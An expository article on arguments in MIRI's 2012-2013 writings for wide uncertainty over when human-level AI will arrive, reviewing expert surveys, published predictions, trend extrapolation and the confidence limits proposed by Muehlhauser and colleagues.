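# Arguments for wide uncertainty over AGI arrival dates in MIRI writing of 2012 and 2013

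## Background: what was being forecast, and by whom

In 2012 and 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, published several texts on when human-level AI might arrive. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches or exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. Informed people's estimates of when it would arrive ranged from a few decades to several thousand years away. The MIRI writers argued that the available evidence was too weak to narrow that range much, and that forecasters should give substantial probability to both early and very late dates.

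### The 2009 exchange

In 2009 Scott Aaronson, then an assistant professor of electrical engineering and computer science at MIT, recorded a conversation for bloggingheads.tv with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and a research fellow there. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that people would soon build an AI able to improve itself, and that it would keep improving until it was far more intelligent than they were. Aaronson had no objection in principle, since he thought this was compatible with the laws of physics, but he doubted it would happen soon. Yudkowsky estimated that it would take one to ten decades, "probably on the lower side of that", and Aaronson estimated a few thousand years.

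Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, argued near the start of his essay *When Will AI Be Created?* (May 2013) that what people should do now depends on when AI will arrive. If AI has a good chance of taking over the direction of history within decades, people should start working to make the outcome good, but if it is thousands of years away, they can attend to other problems. He therefore thought the date had a high "value of information", the decision theorist's term for how much knowing something would improve a choice.

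Muehlhauser trimmed the quotations, which makes Aaronson seem more certain than he was. In the full conversation, Aaronson explained that "a few thousand years" meant "my uncertainty is in the exponent", so the true figure could be hundreds of years or tens of thousands. He cited the field's record. In the 1960s, researchers supposedly thought of computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate, but they later found they were competing with a billion years of evolution. Yudkowsky suggested that Aaronson had felt the problem was very difficult and had converted that feeling into an equally impressive number, 5,000 years. Aaronson said that was basically correct.

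Yudkowsky also took the remark about exponents literally. He said that someone who spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude would expect AI to take about as long again as it has already taken. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where the field got its name, that meant another 50 or 60 years. He noted an odd consequence of this rule, which is that if AI did take 50 more years, then two days before it arrived the same forecaster would expect to wait another century. Aaronson answered that he had not meant the remark literally, because an even spread over all exponents cannot add up to one and so is not a real probability distribution. Four years later, two other people connected with MIRI built a formal forecast on a closely related idea.

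Aaronson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about warning signs. Aaronson expected to see AI reach the level of an ant, then a frog, then a series of further stages. Yudkowsky thought AI had already passed the ant level. "Gosh, how do you judge such things?" Aaronson asked, and neither had a measure to offer. Yudkowsky called the dispute a "battle of the priors", a prior being the probabilities a person assigns before considering a given piece of evidence. In his blog post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Aaronson apologised in case the two had agreed too much.

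### MIRI and its three texts

Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission in those first years was to create a friendly, self-improving AI itself. It took the name MIRI on 30 January 2013. The month before, it had sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) explained that it had agreed to change its name as part of the deal, to avoid confusion between the two. It had also passed its work on teaching rationality to a separate organisation, and now planned to do only research.

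The institute had a stake in the question, because an organisation that exists to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well has little to do if such AI is millennia away. That stake is relevant when reading its forecasts, though its case for its own work required only a real chance of an early date, which a wide distribution provides.

Muehlhauser led the institute from 2011 to 2015. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from before the institute was renamed, credits him with dozens of articles on subjects including technological forecasting. He later took a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell (Krakovna, 2015, *MIRI's New Executive Director*). Anna Salamon, his co-author on the earliest of the three texts, had been a researcher at the institute but had left that role by spring 2013.

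Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import" is a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), which Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart edited for Springer. The book's copyright date is 2012 but it came out in April 2013, so people cite the chapter under either year. Most chapters have a short critical response after them, and the table of contents lists one by Robin Hanson for this chapter. In the summary that MIRI reprinted in *“Singularity Hypotheses” Published* (2013), Muehlhauser and Salamon say they will review the evidence for and against three claims: that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow human-level AI, and that this could destroy everything people value or, if people kept control of it, benefit them enormously. The first claim is a modest one, and the only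 one of the three that forecasts dates.

The definition of human-level AI given above comes from the chapter, though Muehlhauser and Salamon mostly just wrote "AI". A program that can only play chess does not meet it, even if it beats every grandmaster. They distinguished two ways to build human-level AI. One is to write intelligent software from scratch. The other is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would copy the structures of a brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce human cognition, without needing to understand how the brain produces it.

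Muehlhauser and Salamon thought the arrival of brain emulation might be easier to predict than that of other kinds of AGI, because emulation seems to depend mostly on scaling up existing technologies, such as microscopy and large simulations of the cortex. Muehlhauser was more cautious in his 2013 essay, since nobody had yet emulated even the roundworm *C. elegans* and much of the neuroscience was still missing.

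Muehlhauser wrote that essay, a blog post with many footnotes, in a week when several journalists were predicting when AI would arrive (Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* had picked 2040). Aaronson was among the people who commented on a draft. Muehlhauser reviewed the available forecasting methods, found none of them good enough to support a narrow range of dates, and proposed limits on how confident anyone should be. He admitted that he had not explained in detail how the review led to those limits.

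The last of the three texts, "Predicting AGI: What can we say when we know so little?", appeared in December 2013. It was written by Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a student at UC Berkeley. MIRI described it as a working paper in its announcement, *New Paper* (2013). Fallenstein and Mennen forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much progress remains, rather than forecasting AGI directly. They compared that moment to a plane starting to taxi to the runway before takeoff. They called the wait until then the "time to taxi" and argued for a heavy-tailed distribution over it.

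### Timelines, medians and heavy tails

AI forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the year in which someone first builds human-level AI. The median is the year by which arrival has a 50% chance. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance of arrival before it starts and a 10% chance of arrival after it ends.

Suppose three forecasters in 2013 all have 2063 as their median date for the arrival of AI. The first has a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 2063, with a standard deviation of 15 years. The second thinks that AI has about a 1.4% chance of arriving in any year, if it has not arrived already. This yearly chance is called a hazard rate. The third thinks that the chance AI has not arrived after *t* years is 50/(50 + *t*), so her hazard rate falls from 2% a year at the start to 1% a year after 50 years without AI.

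| Timeline | 80% interval | Arrival within 20 years | Wait of over 100 years | Wait of over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 2044–2082 | 2% | 0.04% | practically zero |
| Constant hazard rate | 2021–2179 | 24% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Falling hazard rate | 2019–2463 | 29% | 33% | 9% |

Only the timeline in the bottom row has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of very late dates shrinks more slowly than exponentially. With a constant hazard rate, the chance that AGI has still not arrived declines exponentially, halving every fifty years. In the bottom row, the first halving takes fifty years, the next takes a hundred more, and the third takes two hundred more. This timeline belongs to the Pareto family, the kind that Fallenstein and Mennen defended, in which the chance of a long wait falls as a power of its length.

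All three forecasters have the same median date for AI, but the one with the bell curve can almost ignore the next twenty years, while the one with the heavy tail gives AI more than a one in four chance of arriving in that time. Each distribution places half its probability between now and the median, and a Pareto distribution puts more of that half close to the present than a bell curve, which concentrates it near the median. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded, in a passage MIRI quoted in the announcement, that their distribution favours short-term strategies much more than a normal distribution with the same median does.

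The wide timelines here raise the chance of an early date as well as a late one, so "very uncertain" does not mean "a long way off". Most of the near-term difference comes from giving up the bell curve. The heavy tail adds little to it and matters mainly for dates centuries away. The middle row has no heavy tail and still gives a 24% chance of AGI in the next twenty years.

### The Uncertain Future

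Salamon was already asking people for such distributions before the 2012 chapter. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, presented at a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) objected that the best-known futurists each told one story about what would happen. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, had published date ranges for his predictions without probabilities. Rayhawk and colleagues cited psychological research in which even experts put too much confidence in specific, easily pictured scenarios. They also noted that futurists confidently contradicted one another, and that policymakers who listen to such stories tend to neglect "everything else" that could happen.

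They offered software as a remedy. Seven people, including all five who wrote the paper, had developed the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future* mainly in the summer of 2008, and the institute announced its release in December 2009. It was a web application for answering the question "When will human-level AI be invented?" The home page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the problem into four parts for users to consider: whether human-level AI is possible, how long it would take under business as usual, how a nuclear war or other catastrophe might interrupt research, and how enhancing human brains might speed it up.

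In these parts, users drew a probability curve for each of several quantities, such as how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would continue, or how much computing power it takes to model a brain. Experts' estimates appeared beside the entry box, so that someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk could use an expert's figure. The software then used a continuous-time Bayes net to combine the curves into a probability distribution over dates. In this kind of model, each variable can change at any moment, at a rate that depends on the current state of the variables that influence it.

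Many users found that their own estimates gave less than a 50% chance to the course of events they thought most likely, because the probabilities of its steps multiply. If a course of events has five independent steps and each has an 80% chance of going as expected, the chance that all five do is about 33%.

The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined human-level AI somewhat more loosely than Muehlhauser and Salamon later did, since a system could be worse than people in some domains and still qualify. The developers also answered the complaint that nobody can put probabilities on inventions that do not exist, arguing that people crossing a road look out for cars and not for falling anvils without needing statistics on anvils. They used "probability" to mean the odds at which a person would bet. They warned users that people are usually overconfident and advised, "just widen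 your distributions".

For most questions the developers chose a log-normal curve, which is heavy-tailed and suits a quantity produced by multiplying many independent uncertain factors. It expresses uncertainty over orders of magnitude, so it is a more manageable version of Aaronson's point about the exponent. For answers in calendar years, they counted from 1950.

They admitted that the model treated a user's uncertainties as independent, though such uncertainties are often linked. For example, if a very coarse copy of the brain is good enough, the hardware and the brain scanning would both be easier than expected. If each has a 30% chance of being easy, the chance that both are easy is 9% when they are independent, but 30% when they are always easy or hard together. Assuming independence could therefore make early dates look less likely than the user's own beliefs implied.

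One LessWrong user who worked through the online tool *The Uncertain Future* got a 90% chance of some kind of AI by 2070, and a 48% chance that a catastrophe would curtail research before then. The user did not "deeply endorse" the numbers, and complained that the questions treated 2070 as "the end of time", although the tool was meant to make people think about long tails. By 2013 another reader had pointed out that web browsers had nearly stopped supporting the Java applets the tool ran on. In his 2013 essay, Muehlhauser called it a "simple toy model" and hoped that someone would build something closer to the models climate scientists use. A few months later, Fallenstein and Mennen took the opposite approach, with a forecast that needed hardly any detail about AI.

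## Why no forecasting method was thought good enough for a narrow date

The first argument for a wide distribution is that no forecasting method was good enough to support a narrow one. Muehlhauser and Salamon made part of this argument in their 2012 chapter, and Muehlhauser expanded it in his 2013 essay for MIRI, which covered expert surveys and trend extrapolation. He also listed events that might speed up or slow down research, none of which anyone could date.

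### Gut feelings

Muehlhauser and Salamon warned that a gut feeling about when AI will arrive "is probably wrong". Astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead, and they have checked their methods against many past eclipses. Psychologists who study expert judgement, such as James Shanteau and Daniel Kahneman, found that experts do best when they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive learns this only once, probably decades later, when it is too late to improve.

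A person is well calibrated if the things she thinks 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Muehlhauser passed on advice from Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock to put numbers on predictions so that someone could score them over long periods. Someone who forecasts elections can learn this way that her 80% should have been 60%. Nobody can do that with the date of AI, so in 2013 people had general reasons to think their ranges were too narrow but no direct way to find out by how much.

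Tetlock had also collected many years of political predictions by pundits, which he analysed in a 2005 book. Muehlhauser concluded from the book that pundits found it hard to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. This evidence applies to technology only to the extent that forecasting technology is like forecasting politics.

Some AI forecasts have also been overconfident. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", provided that someone built it within a century. That meant between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years. Neither machine had appeared by the end of its range. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced these predictions to their original sources for a charitable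 foundation that was considering grants on AI risk.

John McCarthy, a founder of the field who started Stanford's AI project in 1963, said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". Muehlhauser could find no earlier record of McCarthy talking like this. He suspected McCarthy had begun as optimistic as his colleagues and widened his range after the first two decades went badly.

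### Surveys of experts

By 2013, several people had asked groups of experts for dates. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a 2011 academic conference on human-level machine intelligence by what year there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that someone would have built AI, assuming no global catastrophe stopped progress. Alexander Kruel interviewed 33 experts by email, and 19 of them gave full numerical answers. He asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and had them assume favourable politics and economics as well as no catastrophe. William Bainbridge asked people at three conferences on the convergence of nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science when the computing power and knowledge would exist to build a machine functionally equivalent to the human brain.

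| Survey | Whose answers the medians describe | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 30 of 35 conference participants | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel | 19 of 33 experts | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Bainbridge | participants at three conferences | – | 2085 | – |

Muehlhauser gave a single median date for Bainbridge's survey. Seth Baum and colleagues surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on machine intelligence and got results close to those of Sandberg and Bostrom's survey.

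Muehlhauser thought these surveys were of little use because people who travel to a conference on human-level AI are more likely than other computer scientists to think it is coming. Kruel's interviews show the size of this effect, since he asked his interviewees the same questions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis by a research project on AI forecasting, found a median date of 2031 among those working specifically on general AI and 2062 among other AI researchers.

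The surveys also left out some sources of delay. Five of Sandberg and Bostrom's 35 respondents doubted, with varying confidence, that anyone would ever build human-level AI, and the published medians cover only the other 30. Respondents who assume there will be no catastrophes will give earlier dates than they would if they allowed for them.

Despite this, Sandberg and Bostrom's enthusiasts gave a wide range. Their median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance are 122 years apart, and 100 of those years fall after 2050. Someone who took this survey at face value would already have a fairly wide distribution. Kruel's respondents were much more certain, with a corresponding gap of 45 years.

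A survey at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop had less enthusiastic respondents but other problems. In it, 41% of respondents thought computers would take more than 50 years to simulate "every aspect of human intelligence", and another 41% said they never would. Many of the respondents were college students. Muehlhauser suspected that some of them took "every aspect" to include consciousness, and that far fewer would have said "never" if the question had been about machines replacing people in almost all jobs.

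Katja Grace of AI Impacts thought the ambiguity of "human-level AI" was one of the better reasons for distrusting the whole literature. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Update on all the AI predictions* that some people use the term to mean a near-perfect replica of a human, while others mean software that can do a person's job more cheaply. Some of the disagreement over dates therefore arises because people are predicting different things. A forecaster who chooses one definition can't discount that part of the spread, because nobody knows how large it is.

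### The 1972 poll

Muehlhauser trusted a 1972 survey more than the rest. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated how many years it would be before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". The survey is appealing because the respondents do not seem to have selected themselves by their enthusiasm for the question. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973, but according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, he wrote very little about how it was done, and it is unclear whether he ran it himself.

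The most common answer was "more than 50 years". Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that most people expected AI not to arrive by 2023, in which case these experts would have been right.

According to his later study, about 27% of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Although the last answer was the most common, nearly six in ten of the scientists expected human-level AI by 2022. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) reported that the median choice was 50 years. The majority were wrong, though many of their errors were smaller than those the early optimists are famous for.

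Even the 42% who were right had given only a lower bound, since "more than 50 years" has no upper end. A scientist who chose it in 1972 could have agreed with Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years, or with most of Yudkowsky's 2009 range, which extended ten decades, to 2109. Muehlhauser himself concluded that the poll gave no evidence that a representative group of experts could predict the arrival of AI to within a few decades. Nobody asked the scientists how confident they were, either, so a respondent who was nearly certain and one who was barely persuaded would have given the same answer.

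The 1972 poll contradicts the popular belief that AI researchers have always predicted human-level AI in about twenty years. Grace noted that the median predicted wait in 1972 was longer than in almost all later surveys, where it was usually thirty to forty years. This weakens the case for shifting all expert forecasts later to correct for habitual optimism, but not the case for widening them. The field was split roughly into thirds between "within 20 years", "20 to 50" and "longer than that", and nobody could tell which third was right.

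### Ninety-five published predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked mainly at predictions people had chosen to publish, rather than at survey answers. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala at MIRI. MIRI had commissioned the researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature since 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI.

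Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and the median expert when a prediction summarised a group. This made the predictions comparable but discarded any uncertainty the predictors had expressed. McCarthy's five to 500 years, for example, would become a wait of about 250 years. The data can therefore show that predictors disagreed, but not how confident each of them was.

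Armstrong and Sotala found that dates fifty years apart were common even among the predictors they counted as experts, and they saw no sign that the experts were converging. They also tested two jokes about the field. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is soon enough to make the work sound important but too far off for anyone to confront the predictor with a mistake. They found some support for this, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones fell 16 to 25 years ahead.

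"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 old predictions that had already failed. This was the paper's most striking claim, but half of it was mistaken.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. One of its eight columns describing how each prediction was reached was headed "expert authority", and 62 predictions carried that label, the same as the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained opinion, so AI researchers who gave reasons for a date had been counted as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong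 and Sotala 2012*, attributed the mistake to a misunderstanding between them about how he had coded the data, and noted that Grace could find it only because they had published the spreadsheet.

Armstrong then recounted, with the predictors sorted by what they worked on:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
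| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse". AI Impacts had meanwhile edited the dataset, removing duplicates, survey summaries and entries collected in a biased way, and adding a few predictions, which left 65. For predictions made since 2000, it found a median of 2033 among 13 researchers on general AI and 2051 among 16 other AI researchers.

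The groups did differ, so the claim that expertise made no difference lost its support. But Grace's team did not have time to redo the comparison with a proper classification of experts, so nobody established that expertise did make a difference. The gap has two obvious explanations. Researchers who work on general AI may know something that other AI researchers do not, or people who already expect general AI soon may be more likely to work on it. Grace thought this selection was real, but the data are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

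Selection also affects who publishes a prediction. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the public statements did, as one would expect if people with surprising views are keener to publish them. The corrected dataset was also narrow. By Muehlhauser's count, about 70% of it came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, or from Kruel's interviews. Yudkowsky belonged to the second group, and Kruel published most of his interviews on LessWrong, a website that MIRI created. The published predictions and the surveys in the 2013 essay therefore overlap, and treating them as separate evidence counts Kruel's respondents twice.

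The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it sounds. It includes only 15 failed predictions, and it leaves out old long-range predictions because their dates had not passed by 2012. Some of the famous failures are also doubtful. *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The dataset's six earliest predictions were unusually optimistic, but the 1972 poll covered about ten times as many people, most of whom were not.

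After these corrections, the 2012 paper still shows that informed people disagree. Armstrong and Sotala had called for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any prediction of a date, and this disagreement matters more to that recommendation than whether experts predict better than amateurs.

### Hardware, software and chess

Trend extrapolation is the obvious alternative to asking people. Forecasters most often extrapolated computing power, which had grown regularly for decades. They estimated how much computation the brain performs and used the trend to predict when a computer would match it. The science fiction writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge argued this way in 1993. When he reprinted the article in 2003, he conceded that a sufficiently powerful computer would still need the right software.

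Armstrong and Sotala distinguished grind from insight. Grind is work that gets done if enough people put in enough hours, and outsiders can use similar projects to estimate how long it will take. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Predicting AI directly from Moore's law assumes that the whole problem is grind, and they thought anyone making such a forecast should argue that no new ideas were needed. They made a partial exception for whole brain emulation, whose supporters had argued in detail that it was mostly grind.

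Mathematics gives some idea of how badly people predict insight. In 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 unsolved problems. Mathematicians solved some quickly and others only after decades, and many were still open when Muehlhauser wrote. Hilbert also misjudged the order in which three proofs would come. In a lecture in the early 1920s he said, roughly, that everyone present would probably see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that the square root of 2 raised to the power of itself is transcendental (meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The transcendence proof came within a few years, Fermat's last theorem took until 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved in 2013.

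AI forecasters were in a worse position than Hilbert, who had a written list of problems, because AI researchers did not know which ideas were missing or how many. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged that the position would improve if any one of several insights could lead to AI on its own, but they saw no good reason to assume this.

Muehlhauser's examples of software progress varied too much in pace to support a simple extrapolation. Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation, reported that a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. In chess, Deep Junior reached world-champion level in 2003 with a hundredth of the computing speed that IBM's Deep Blue had used in 1997. Both software gains work out to a little over a doubling of efficiency every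 year. But Muehlhauser also cited a method for checking proofs that improved by 20 orders of magnitude in one step, and other areas where progress had been very slow.

More importantly, none of these figures measures distance from human-level AI. Some people had tried to estimate what share of human abilities machines already had and how fast that share was growing, but nobody knew how to divide human abilities into units or how much weight to give each one. Machines had made good progress by 2013 if arithmetic, chess and walking across a room count equally, but they had hardly started if walking across a room counts a thousand times as much as chess.

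Chess was the best evidence against Muehlhauser's pessimism about forecasting, and he reported it. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Deep Blue did so in 1997. Of the 43 who answered, one guessed that year, 13 guessed between 1992 and 1995, 28 guessed between 1998 and 2056, and one said "never". Two thirds of them guessed too late, even though they built chess programs and such programs had been improving steadily for twenty years. Kurzweil got the date almost exactly right by extending the trend.

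The chess case fits Tetlock's finding that simple extrapolation is hard to beat. It also means that experts' scattered guesses do not prove an event unpredictable, since the chess program builders' answers covered more than sixty years even though a good forecast was available. Muehlhauser replied that chess had a measure that rose predictably and a known level on it that counted as success. That level was the world champion's playing strength, so everyone could see how far the programs had to go. As far as he knew, nobody had found such a measure for human-level AI. He thought one was worth looking for, so his objection to trend extrapolation was about the state of knowledge in 2013 and could lapse if someone found one.

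### Events that could change the pace

Even a good trend could stop holding. Muehlhauser listed four developments that might slow progress and four that might speed it up.

Moore's law might end. Individual processors had stopped getting much faster in 2004, which forced programmers to split their work across many processors. The amount of computation per dollar was still growing, though. The easy discoveries might run out, so that each further advance took more effort. War, economic collapse or a natural disaster might stop research. People might also no longer want to continue as the machines became more powerful, which the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter both thought was the most likely obstacle.

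Other developments might bring AGI sooner. Neuroscientists might work out the brain's algorithms, which programmers could then copy. Drugs, brain implants or genetic selection might produce more capable scientists. Quantum computers might help, although Muehlhauser expected them to give large speedups only on particular kinds of problem. An event like the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, which spurred the space race, might convince governments that smarter-than-human machines were coming and set off a race to build them. Muehlhauser was not sure that states would behave this way, and noted that the United States had not taken full advantage of its few years as the only nuclear power.

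Uncertain events like these widen a distribution even when their effects cancel out on average. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 is certain that AI would take 40 years if nothing unusual happened. Suppose also that each of the eight developments has an independent 30% chance of happening, and that each obstacle doubles the wait and each accelerator halves it. The median is still 40 years, but the chance that the wait is exactly 40 years falls to 30%. There is a 12% chance that it is ten years or less and a 12% chance that it is 160 years or more. The forecaster's 80% range now runs from 10 to 160 years, even though the forecaster is still certain how long AI would take if nothing unusual happened.

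The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. Muehlhauser gave no probabilities for his eight developments and did not say how much each would matter. If the obstacles are more likely than the accelerators, the whole distribution spreads out and moves later. The developments may also be linked. A race between governments would bring money for neuroscience and quantum computing, so several accelerators might arrive together and make very early dates more likely than they are in the example.

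A sceptic could also answer that some trends have survived history's many surprises. Armstrong and Sotala proposed testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone differently. Moore's law did well on this test because it seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A forecaster with an equally robust trend leading all the way to AI could ignore most of Muehlhauser's list, because the trend would already reflect the usual good and bad luck. No such trend was available, so the list remained a reason for wide uncertainty.

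### From bad forecasts to a wide distribution

In *How We're Predicting AI*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, Armstrong (2012) argued that a forecaster who says AI will arrive in 2040 implies that every expert who named a different date is wrong and has missed something the forecaster has seen. That would take extraordinary evidence. He added that a forecaster who spreads probability over more years contradicts fewer experts. When a listener asked whether he meant that AI would probably come later than people thought, Armstrong said the uncertainty ran in both directions, because a crucial insight might arrive tomorrow. His own 80% range, which he admitted he had not fully formalised, was 5 to 100 years.

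This reasoning has a gap, because the failure of forecasting methods justifies a wide distribution only if a person's remaining beliefs also leave the date uncertain. Someone whose thermometer breaks in July does not conclude that it might be freezing outside, because he still knows what July is like. Similarly, Aaronson could have rejected every survey on Muehlhauser's list and still expected AI in a few thousand years, since he had never relied on the surveys.

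The best reply is that the owner of the broken thermometer can be confident because he has lived through many Julys, while AI forecasters have no similar experience to rely on. A narrow range for AI would need some comparable support, such as a good record of past forecasts, a measure of progress or a detailed model of the remaining work. Muehlhauser looked for these and could not find them. Anyone who still held a narrow range in 2013 should have been able to name the evidence for it. Aaronson had more or less conceded in 2009 that his own number expressed a feeling.

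Disagreement between forecasters is another reason for wide uncertainty. Someone who cannot tell which of several forecasters is right should divide her probability among them, and the result is wide even if each forecaster is precise. For example, an equal mixture of two bell curves, one centred 20 years away and the other 100, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, has a standard deviation of 41 years. This is because the variance of a mixture is the average variance of its parts plus the variance of their centres (100 + 1,600, whose square root is 41). Weighting every prediction in Armstrong's recount equally gives a crude mixture of this kind, with a 36% chance of AI in 10 to 25 years and a 22% chance of a wait of more than 75 years.

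Equal weights are a choice, and the people in Armstrong's table were not a representative sample of any group. Giving ordinary AI researchers more weight than futurists would move the combined forecast later, and the reverse would move it earlier. The argument from bad forecasting shows that a person's range should be wider than a typical forecaster's, but not how much wider or where its middle should be. It gives especially little guidance on dates more than a century away, which few of the predictors had discussed.

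Another of Armstrong's arguments did not depend on distrusting forecasters. He thought the best available forecasts were those for whole brain emulation, because the forecasters had divided the problem into parts and stated their assumptions. His colleague Sandberg had simulated the arrival of emulation many times under three scenarios, and the resulting dates were spread across the whole century. Armstrong argued that if the most careful method gave an uncertainty of about a hundred years, people using cruder methods should not claim less uncertainty.

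This supports a range of that size, but it also counts against much longer waits. By Muehlhauser and Salamon's definition, a working emulation of a human brain would be human-level AI, so human-level AI cannot arrive later than emulation. Someone who believed that emulation would probably arrive within the century would therefore have to give a low probability to a wait of several centuries. To give it a large probability, she would have to doubt Sandberg's model, as Muehlhauser did when he pointed out how much neuroscience was still missing.

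Grace, who had studied the predictions for longer than almost anyone, suspected that most were gut reactions because she had looked for reasoning behind them and found little. She still expected them to be "somewhat informative" and knew of few better sources. The more recent surveys agreed fairly well with each other, with medians between 2040 and 2050. That is a reason to put a good share of one's probability near the middle of the century, though it would be a stronger reason if anybody knew how such forecasts usually turn out. A member of Armstrong's audience asked whether he had checked how far off predictions had been for other hard inventions that people eventually made. Armstrong said that this was a very good idea but that he had not done it, mainly because he had no convenient database of predictions in any other field.

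## The limits on confidence proposed in 2012 and 2013, and how much they rule out

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Salamon set an upper limit on how confident anyone should be about when AGI will arrive, but they did not say exactly how wide a range of dates should be. Muehlhauser set a different limit in his 2013 essay.

### The two limits

In the 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that it was a mistake to be 90% confident that AI would arrive this century, because earlier confident predictions had failed and obstacles might slow research. They also thought it was a mistake to be 90% confident that AI would not arrive this century. Researchers had already reached several difficult milestones, and progress might speed up, for example if machines automated part of science or if the advantages of being first drew in more effort. Whole brain emulation also seemed possible and comparatively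 predictable. They concluded that there was "a significant probability" of AI this century.

Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI used a lower confidence threshold and different dates. He wrote that anyone confident that AI will come in the next 30 years, or that it will take more than 100, "is pretending to know too much". He suggested 70% as the threshold for "confident" but did not derive the figure.

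| Limit | Too confident of an early date | Too confident of a late date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 chapter | 90% before 2100 | 90% after 2100 |
| 2013 essay | 70% before 2043 | 70% after 2113 |

Survey respondents usually give the year by which they think AI has a given chance of arriving, and the limits can be restated in those terms. Under the 2012 limit, a forecaster's year for a 10% chance must fall before 2100, and the year for a 90% chance must fall after 2100. Under the 2013 limit, the year for a 30% chance must fall before 2113, and the year for a 70% chance must fall after 2043.

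### What the limits permit

Muehlhauser thought that the 2013 limit constrained his own distribution "quite a lot". A sceptic could reply that it constrains hardly anything. Suppose Ann gives AI a 69% chance of arriving before 2043 and a 31% chance of arriving after 2113, while Bill gives 31% to the earlier period and 69% to the later one. Both keep to the 2013 limit, and also to the 2012 limit, since Ann's chance of AI this century is 69% and Bill's is 31%. Yet Ann's median is before 2043 and Bill's is after 2113, so the limits allow a median on either side of the century's end.

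Neither limit restricts how Ann and Bill spread their probability within each period, so Ann could put her whole 69% on 2014 and Bill could put his on the year 5000. Later in 2013, a LessWrong user told Muehlhauser that AI was more likely than not to take off in the 2020s. Muehlhauser was astonished and said he needed a practical way to make "apocalypse bets". But his own limit allows that view, as long as the total chance of arrival by 2043 is below 70%.

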